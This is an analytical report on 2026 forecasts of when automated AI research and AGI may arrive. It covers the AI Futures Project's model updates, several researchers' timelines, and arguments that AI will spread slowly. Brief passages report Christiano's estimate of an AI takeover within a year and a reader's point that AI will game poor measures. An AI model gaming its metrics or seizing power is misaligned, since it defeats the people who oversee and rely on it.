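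The April shift came mainly from coding agents, which had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. In August he was encouraged that three different methods, based on task length, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave him nearly the same date. Lifland's forecast stayed later because he allows for unknown mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. He had also added more than a year to the date for a superhuman coder given by the *AI 2027* version of the model, and he later thought his own date looked more accurate.

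### The November update

The forecast dates shifted sharply on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.74), reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

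Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to be twice as fast.

All the authors now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

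| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' reports of their own productivity, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more research speed each new point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
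| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software without extra chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods based on research taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they may give dates that are too late. On the other hand, the labour method assumes that employees' reports are accurate, and the date from Davidson's model applies only if software improvements alone can start a runaway feedback loop.

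The filtered model gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. It uses the existing model, with all its ranges of values, but keeps only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs match. Those runs have strong feedback, and half of them reach the researcher milestone by February. But a model in which the true outcome is this unlikely may be wrong, and in that case its fastest runs are no better a guide than the others. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the dates later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical run that reaches 1.7.

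The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If the factor were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2, and there would be much less reason to move the dates.

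### Why the earlier models missed

The group has now found errors in both directions. In December 2025 it concluded that the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted progress that was too fast. With Lifland's settings, the replacement model moved the forecast for a superhuman coder about five years later. About two of those years came from lowering the estimated effect of early, partial automation. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though each further improvement is harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated how much partial automation helps. About two more years came from accounting for the chips that experiments need and expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.

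Lifland and colleagues had just lowered their estimate of the effect of early automation, but the November evidence suggested that the effect was stronger than their new model allowed. They consider that the model's values or its structure could be wrong, and one of their leading explanations concerns AI coding just short of the Automated Coder level. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. In December, Kokotajlo had also thought that the benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because he thought companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at the same pace.

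Zvi has a less technical explanation. He thinks forecasters were correcting their own failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He may be right, though there were good reasons to discount what the companies said about themselves. Either way, METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months, and it could move back as quickly if later measurements don't support it.

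### Other forecasters

Paul Christiano reached similar dates in three lectures in Toronto in the same week. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique behind modern chatbots, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. He expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research (80,000 Hours, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate of the chance that AI actually takes over next year, which is not a forecast of when AI will be capable of doing so.

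His main analogy is mathematics, where he argued that AI had produced more advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but said it also attracts much more money and attention. The need for computing power seems the more serious difference. A program can check a formal proof quickly, while an idea for training a better AI may need a long and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works.

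Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been predicting early dates for some time. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. His company has also predicted what he calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions that outsiders could have checked. Its author expected the prediction to fail. Amodei's forecasts warrant caution because he sells the product he is forecasting, but he also sees the inside of a leading company and has publicly argued for a slower pace.

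Zvi, who agrees with much of this, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility. He points out that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates make large differences to the date. He advises making plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

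### Whether research skill brings general skill

A system could be excellent at AI research but poor at running a firm's accounts, negotiating with a landlord or managing a difficult employee. AI research happens on computers, the results come back as numbers, and a failed experiment usually wastes only money and time. The model is little help here because it tracks coding and research taste, and the AI Futures Project describes the conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough".

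The reply is that automated AI research would remove the gaps. Kokotajlo thinks current AI could really be limited in learning on the job and in learning from as few examples as people need, but he doubts that either limit would stop AI from automating AI research. A company could work around these limits by collecting experience from all its agents, keeping large files of notes and retraining its models often. Once automated researchers have sped up progress, he expects them to find methods that remove the limits. On this view, nobody has to teach an AI bookkeeping in advance, because the automated researchers will build one that learns it as a person does.

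This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that today's weaknesses must last, but it is less convincing about how quickly they will be overcome. Better learning methods would reduce the amount of experience an AI needs, but somebody still has to test whether it can run a business for a year, and some of that evidence takes a year to collect. Christiano thinks this matters less than it seems. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people little chance of competing with it. That might well be true of hacking or chip design, though it is harder to believe of work that depends on knowing particular people.

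Delays may also arise within research. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of virtual researchers might not bring a rapid explosion, because much research can't be done in parallel. One experiment often has to finish before anyone knows which to run next. Halstead made a related adjustment to his August forecast. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, to allow for steps that a neat mathematical model leaves out.

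Evidence on AI research taste is only beginning to appear. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. The AI Futures Project notes that this was only on tasks with verifiable answers. Choosing a research direction that will prove useful in two years is a different kind of task, and the step from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher may depend on it most.

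## The forecast of agents first and general intelligence within about ten years

Some forecasters expect useful agents well before artificial general intelligence (AGI). They think today's methods can produce agents worth paying for, but AGI also needs abilities nobody has built yet, such as learning on the job. At the end of 2025, most of the best-known of these forecasters expected AGI within about ten years. During 2026, several moved their forecasts earlier, and one, Dwarkesh Patel, came to accept much of the argument about automated AI research.

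### Hassabis's shortening timetable

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until 2026. He is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by artificial general intelligence (AGI) he means AI that matches every mental ability people have. An AI that is superb at mathematics but has a poor memory would therefore not qualify.

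In April 2026 Hassabis named several problems that researchers still had to solve: AI doesn't learn continually from new experience, loses track of information during long tasks, and makes basic mistakes in reasoning. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he also considers greater consistency essential. For Hassabis, then, consistency is part of general intelligence, and a system that did brilliant work in many fields but sometimes made childish mistakes wouldn't be AGI.

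Hassabis's predicted dates for general intelligence have changed quickly. The April and June figures come from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper).

| When he spoke | His forecast for AGI | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
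| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Between December and October, the early end of his range moved by about two years and the late end by about six. So the main change is that he no longer allows for the long delay that would result if one of the missing abilities turned out to be very hard to build.

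His reasons are less clear. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October. Tom's Guide credits the progress of agents, and 澎湃新闻 credits Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, but neither quotes him saying so. In April he had called computing power the biggest bottleneck. That is consistent with his list of missing abilities if researchers mostly need chips to test ways of adding those abilities.

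In May, Hassabis told the news site Axios that today's agents were essentially a practice run for AGI. The comparison makes sense because agents act on their users' behalf. A firm that gives one access to its bank account has to decide what the agent may do alone, who checks it and who pays for its mistakes. It is better to settle those questions while the agent's abilities are still limited. Hassabis also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His dates may still be sincere, but a forecaster who wants to alert people has a reason to favor earlier ones.

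### Minimal and full AGI

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, divides AGI into two stages in Google DeepMind's December podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Minimal AGI only has to do what people typically can, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including inventing new physical theories and writing great symphonies.

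His test for minimal AGI has two parts. The system first has to match typical human performance on every one of perhaps thousands of tasks. Then a team of people gets a month or two to look for an ordinary cognitive task at which it fails, and they may examine its inner workings. If they find one, the system isn't minimal AGI. This is much stricter than requiring a high average score, since a system that passed 99% of the tasks would still fail.

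At the time of the interview, Legg thought that AI was far better than people at languages and general knowledge but still failed at many ordinary tasks. It was poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as anyone starting a job must. It was also shaky at reasoning about pictures. It might not work out that a blue car in the distance was bigger than a red one close by, and it struggled to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacles to fixing these failings. Some needed the right kind of training data, he said, and others needed new algorithms. For continual learning, he suggested storing new information in a separate memory and later training it into the model. He expected AI to become much more reliable as developers fixed these problems.

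Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, a forecast he had held since 2009. In December he guessed that it was about two years away, but said it could be anywhere from one to five. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028.

Hassabis's AGI is closer to Legg's full version than to his minimal one. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), Hassabis illustrates it by asking whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's 1905 discoveries. Very few people could pass that test. Both men seem to be talking about 2028, but Hassabis expects AI to achieve much more by then or soon after.

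In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised his probability from 50% to 65%. The new figure is presumably for minimal AGI, as the 50% was, though the report refers only to AGI. It is also unclear whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028, which are about 13 and 25 months after the report.

The same report links the change to a run of scientific results. In the most striking one, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November it had passed the main checks run by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the institute that offers a prize for the proof had not yet recognized it.

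Results like this are weak evidence for minimal AGI. Very few people can prove a famous conjecture, so minimal AGI doesn't require it, and a system that can do it may still be unable to learn a new job. Such results are more relevant to the time between Legg's two stages, minimal and full AGI. If AI acquires many exceptional abilities while it still has ordinary failings, developers will have less left to do after they fix the last of those failings, and full AGI could arrive less than three years after minimal AGI.

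### What Karpathy revised

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, dismissed the agents of the time as slop. He thought it would take about ten years to make them work, and spoke of a "decade of agents". Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared them to a powerful alien tool.

Karpathy changed his mind about how much coding agents could already do and how quickly they were changing his profession, which is a narrower change than the complete reversal Wiblin presents. In his December statement, which was about programming, he gave no new date for AGI and did not claim that agents could now do an employee's job in other fields. His October forecast was clearly too pessimistic about programming, but it may still turn out to be right about other work, since the best agents still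 could not reliably close a firm's books a year later.

### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave one of the clearest reasons for expecting a delay. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his show, and had found it hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models. He rejected the idea that big companies were slow to use AI because their managers were stuck in their ways. He blamed his own difficulty largely on the models' lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. A bookkeeper who hears in March that the van lease belongs in another account gets it right in April and absorbs hundreds of such corrections over a year, but a model that doesn't retain them has to be told again.

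Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that AI companies' spending suggested an AI that learns like a person was not close. The companies were paying suppliers to create practice tasks that taught models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste if such an AI were close, because it would learn Excel on the job as new employees do. He called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term", and expected AGI in a decade or two.

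This is suggestive but doesn't establish the date, because a company that expected a humanlike learner in three years could still make money from Excel skills in the meantime. It might also want specialized skills to automate its own research, which could then produce that learner.

Patel now accepts something close to that second possibility. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

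METR's report on Anthropic and a result in mathematics both contributed to the change. OpenAI had announced that a model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Critics reply that AI proves things without asking deep questions or opening up new areas. Patel thinks this limitation matters much less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a method works and don't need a theory of why. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Its main ingredient was already known, and a researcher friend of his believes that people could have invented the whole design two years earlier. A system that can run continuously and connect ideas from neighbouring fields might find many such missed opportunities.

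In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that current models are less productive because they learn poorly, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about how soon models will learn well. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks this progress will include general learning ability.

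Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure, because an AI will find ways to game a poor measure. He answered that good measures of general progress exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he funded of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering text and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers might be able to as well.

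That answer is reasonable for the early part of training but weaker for learning on the job. When its harness preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra already masters the small unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, often in fewer moves than people need. But Patel says it still can't replace his editor. So progress on quick tests of learning may be weak evidence of whether a system can improve at a job over several months.

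### Why the last abilities might take years

Agents went from "slop" to transforming programming in a few months, but the remaining abilities may take years. They may be different in kind from the abilities that improved quickly. Legg says that continual learning needs changes to a model's design as well as more data. Tim Genewein, also of Google DeepMind, points to weaknesses in modelling the world, making decisions and forming fundamentally new concepts. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on his essay, notes that researchers disagree about whether existing designs can overcome these weaknesses.

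The long tail of failings could also delay general intelligence, even if progress never slows. Suppose people can typically do 1,000 kinds of cognitive task, AI fails at 400 of them, and developers halve the number of failures every six months. After one year, only 100 failures remain and the AI passes 90% of the tasks, so someone watching the average score would think the job was nearly finished. But getting from 100 failures to fewer than one takes another three and a half years, and the AI would not pass Legg's test until then. Naam's finding that AI has improved more slowly on real work inside OpenAI than forecasts predicted is consistent with this, since real work includes more of the tasks in the long tail.

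People who expect AGI sooner reply that automated research would speed up the halvings. In an invented example, if the first takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, all nine take about 19 months instead of 54. Zvi makes the argument in terms of research taste, saying that people are still needed because they have better ideas, and that once this changes, "the rest follows". Both sides can accept the same list of missing abilities and still differ by years, because they disagree about whether research will speed up.

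Recent history gives the reply some support. Wiblin says that, as far as he could tell, agents became useful in late 2025 without any progress on continual learning or the other supposed blockers. More data and computing power made each step less likely to go wrong, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. In a task with 100 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 98% to 99.5% raises the chance of a flawless run from about 13% to 61%, so a small improvement can look like a sudden new ability. This is a reason to doubt claims that agents must wait for a particular breakthrough. But a year's bookkeeping has far more steps than a coding task and fewer ways to notice mistakes, so more data and computing power may not be enough to reach AGI.

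In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that most groups had underestimated progress, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Progress that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18. If Hassabis's estimate of two to three years were off by the same factor, AGI would come between late 2028 and late 2035. This calculation is crude because errors in six-month forecasts may be a poor guide to errors in longer ones, but the result covers most of the range he gave in December 2025.

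Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in November, expects AI to gain specific abilities quickly but full automation to take longer. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

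## The forecast of several decades

Two separate arguments lead people to expect that general intelligence, or its effects, will take several decades. The first is that language models lack something essential, and nobody has yet built the replacement. The second is that even a very capable AI would change work slowly, because firms, professions and laws change slowly. Either could be right without the other. If language models cannot lead to general intelligence but firms adopt new tools quickly, little will change until a better design appears, and then a lot will change at once. If the models keep improving but firms adopt them slowly, a laboratory could have a general AI in 2028 while most bookkeepers still have their jobs in 2045. Only the first argument bears directly on forecasts of ability, such as the expert panel's median of 2050.

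### World models

Yann LeCun accepts that language models are useful and have a market. In Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, he firmly rejects the idea that they will lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which Brown University (2026) reports has raised over $1 billion. He calls the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS".

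LeCun wants to build AI around a world model, which predicts what the world will be like after a given action. CNIL's *From language models to world models*, an explainer from the French data-protection authority, stresses this ability to predict possible futures. A robot clearing a table could use a world model to plan. It would predict what would happen if it pulled the tablecloth, or if it lifted the glasses first, and choose the action that it predicted would come closest to clearing the table without breaking anything.

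A language model predicts the next piece of text, called a token. It can give every possible token a probability because there is a fixed list of them, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language, according to IT之家's *"AI 教父"杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界* ("'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: the next generation of AI must understand the real world"). He thinks this explains why language models do well at programming and mathematics while no car can yet drive itself everywhere, even though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

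CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố* sets out the calculation he uses to support the argument. A large language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 90 terabytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes). That is as much raw data as the largest models train on, and the child has learned from it how objects move and what causes what.

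The byte count is weaker evidence than it looks, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and most of the bytes add little. Children blind from birth also grow up intelligent without any visual data. But they do learn by touching things and moving around, so LeCun may still be right that acting in the world teaches something text doesn't.

The results of 2026 count against LeCun's claim that planning needs a purpose-built world model. If he were right, agents without one should plan badly, yet Wiblin noted that coding agents became useful in late 2025 without any visible progress on world models. GPT-6 Astra also mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to work out what each action does. Language models have apparently learned to predict consequences well enough for code and small deterministic games. LeCun can reply that these settings are predictable,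 but he would need to say in advance which kinds of office work are predictable too, because otherwise he could treat every new success as an exception.

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or industrial sensor data. "Useless" goes too far, since even GPT-5 earned some marks for visual processing on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. But he also pointed to the lack of domestic robots, and nobody sells one that can take over a household's chores.

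Even if LeCun is right, general intelligence may not be decades away. The timing depends on how long the replacement takes to build, and he founded a company because he thinks he can build it. A bookkeeper also doesn't need to know how a glass falls. The job requires understanding cause and effect inside a firm, such as how a large customer's late payment would affect cash in June, and text and accounts might be enough to teach that.

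### Unreliable generalization

Gary Marcus's objection applies to office work as much as to robots. He has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others, and he favours combining them with explicit rules and symbols. In spring 2025, he and Ernest Davis applied this argument to METR's graph of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They wrote that computers could answer some questions reliably and not others, and that the graph didn't show "which is which" or when computers would be able to answer any particular question. They also suspected that companies had trained their models heavily on software problems, where a program can check the answers, and warned that progress might be different elsewhere.

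They were too pessimistic about how well the graph would predict progress in software. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale, so extending the line would have given a good forecast. Their doubts about other work seem more accurate. They mocked a prediction circulating online that within 12 months AI would do "a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people over an hour. In January 2026, with about three months left, the best agent still did badly on Mercor's tasks from banking, consulting and law, though by November the best one did well on a somewhat clearer version. If those tasks are a fair guide, the prediction was wrong about the date, but perhaps only by months. However, they were tidier than the "messiest" tasks in the prediction.

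The strong version of the broader claim about generalization, that these systems can't handle anything truly new, is hard to maintain after ARC-AGI-3. In early 2025 sceptics could point to an earlier set of ARC puzzles that were easy for people but on which the best models scored below 5%, though few would choose that example now.

The weaker version, that nobody can predict where a system will fail, still fits the evidence, including agents' poor record of getting Mercor's accounting tasks right every time. This version also matters most for the first milestone, because a manager can stop checking an agent's work only if its failures are very rare or easy to anticipate.

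Some old failures have disappeared in a way that partly supports Marcus. His article used the spelling of "strawberry" as a test, because models often miscounted the letter r. An agent can now write a short program that counts the letters exactly. This pairing of a model with a tool that follows explicit rules is close to the combination he recommends, though companies reached it by training ordinary language models to learn when to use tools.

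Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. In March of that year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the agents of late 2025, and some respondents may have changed their minds since, as Karpathy and Patel did. The 76% could also be right about scaling even if general intelligence arrives in 2029, because companies have not only enlarged their models but also trained them by trial and reward and given them tools and better memory.

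### AI as a normal technology

The argument about society is based on how people take up technology, so it doesn't depend on language models failing. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that appeared within two weeks of *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word allows for enormous effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published a month after GPT-5 disappointed many users, they warned that anyone who had come to their view because of GPT-5 might not have understood it.

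Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides the process into four steps, and Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. The last column applies the steps to bookkeeping.

| Step | What happens | Narayanan's example | In bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Language models | A model can understand a set of accounts |
| Innovation | Companies build products | An AI code editor | An agent connects to the bank and keeps a record of every entry |
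| Adoption | People choose to use them | Individuals making simple apps | A few firms let the agent prepare the monthly close |
| Diffusion | Organizations, laws and habits adapt | Extreme personalization | Auditors, lenders and tax offices accept books that no person has checked |

A new model can speed up the first step in a day, but the other steps proceed at their own pace. Electric motors are the classic example. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

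Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption can also slow the invention of better AI, because researchers depend on what they learn from real use. On this point their view conflicts most directly with forecasts for 2027 and 2028. In *AI 2027*, for example, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Slow adoption matters little if AI can learn what it needs from code, simulations and its own experiments, but it matters a great deal if AI has to learn to do a firm's accounts from thousands of real firms over several years.

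Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays, of decades, in safety-critical work. Part of the reason is that rare errors take a long time to measure. Suppose a hospital will let an AI set drug doses alone only when it is 95% sure that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. The hospital needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without a serious error, because a system with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would get through that many only 5% of the time (0.9999^30,000). At 100 cases a month, that takes 25 years. Fifty such hospitals that pooled their records would need only six months, so the length of the delay depends partly on whether institutions cooperate. But a new version of the model could behave differently, and then much of the testing would have to start again.

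In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and members of the *AI 2027* team expect that, unless strong AGI arrives first, AI will reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. An agent that is consistent across domains would then arrive no earlier than 2030. The condition matters a lot because the *AI 2027* team now thinks that Top-Expert-Dominating AI could well arrive before 2028.

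### Whether AGI is a useful milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), call it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone. They say it isn't a clear or actionable threshold, because the important effects come from long diffusion rather than a sudden breakthrough. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, for example, its president announced the AGI era but could not say which model had begun it. An accountant who was checking an agent's reconciliations on 2 September had the same reasons to check them on 4 September.

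Their argument is stronger against the word "AGI" than against thresholds in general. A company that no longer needed human researchers would know it, and governments could prepare for that event. Narayanan (2026) makes an exception for something of this kind in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. He says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously, but he denies that anything a company achieves in the lab could suddenly put everyone out of work, and he expects future jobs to be radically different. He was still defending the general view in October, when Klein (2026) interviewed him in *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

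The exception considerably narrows the disagreement with Kokotajlo and Lifland. Both sides can accept that AI spreads like earlier technologies until it can improve itself, which leaves them to dispute when that happens and how much it changes. The exception also makes the framework harder to test, because neither a weak model nor a strong one counts against it. Programming offers one of the better tests. In the title of a June 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't". Software companies face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than almost any other organization, so if the programming profession disappeared within a few years, that would be strong evidence against the framework.

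### How many firms use AI

In November 2025, 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By July 2026 the figure was 22%. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% by March 2031. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach 50% in spring 2029. Both projections count a firm as using AI even if one employee uses it to draft e-mails. They also count every firm equally, regardless of how many people it employs.

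McKinsey's August 2026 survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries also asked about results. Only 37% said AI contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. That share was no higher than a year earlier, although the share of large companies expanding their use of agents had risen from 27% to 40%. A missing effect on profits could mean that the tools don't help, that firms spent the time they saved on other things, or that competition passed the savings on to customers. The historian Lee Vinsel thinks individuals are following the usual pattern too, and writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

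Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of users. Wiblin says that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, which is almost a threefold rise in six months. The share of US firms using AI rose by only about a fifth in eight months. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies also sell to individuals and to firms abroad, but much of the growth must have come from existing users paying far more. Wiblin takes this as strong evidence that these customers get real value from AI. So most of the economy still uses AI lightly, and heavy use is concentrated in a few areas, above all programming.

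Slow adoption alone is weak evidence about what AI can do. A firm may avoid an agent because the agent can't do the work, because nobody has built a product around it, or because the managers haven't got round to it. The agents that impressed programmers also appeared only in late 2025, so the July figure reflects about eight months of experience with them. New companies provide better evidence, because they have strong reasons to adopt agents quickly and no old software to replace or accounts staff who might object. If agents could keep a year's books, new companies would be running without bookkeepers or accountants, and their older competitors would notice. If even new companies still pay people to check the work several years from now, it will be hard to attribute the delay to habit.

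### Hiring a complete worker

People who expect a faster transition reply that electricity is the wrong comparison. A motor does only one thing, so factories had to reorganize around it, but a system that can do a whole job can fill a role that a person held. A firm that hires a bookkeeper gives her a login and an e-mail address without reorganizing first, and she asks about anything she doesn't understand. An AI that could start work the same way would need hardly any new procedures, and it could help with whatever reorganization remained.

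The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole debate to whether AI can do everything a person can do, but better. If it can, it is almost a tautology that no jobs are left, and if it can't, some jobs remain. He suggests teaching AI any missing skill by paying enough people to record themselves using it and adding the recordings to the next round of training. He rejects the objection that someone must still manage the AIs, because managing is another skill people can record.

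The reply is right that much of the delay comes from incomplete systems. If an agent does nine-tenths of a job, the firm must work out who does the rest and who checks the handover, and a complete worker removes that problem. It would also shorten the innovation step, since one product could serve thousands of kinds of firm. But recordings are most useful for work that people do often and finish quickly, and much less useful for decisions like a chief executive's, whose results may take years to show.

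Firms also don't hire people as easily as the comparison suggests. They rely on references, professional licences, insurance and the knowledge that a dishonest bookkeeper can go to prison, and none of these is settled yet for AI. A model that misunderstood a new tax rule could also spoil the accounts of 100,000 firms in the same month, where a human bookkeeper's mistake would affect only one. Insurers and regulators would therefore have good reason to move slowly even if the model were better than the average bookkeeper.

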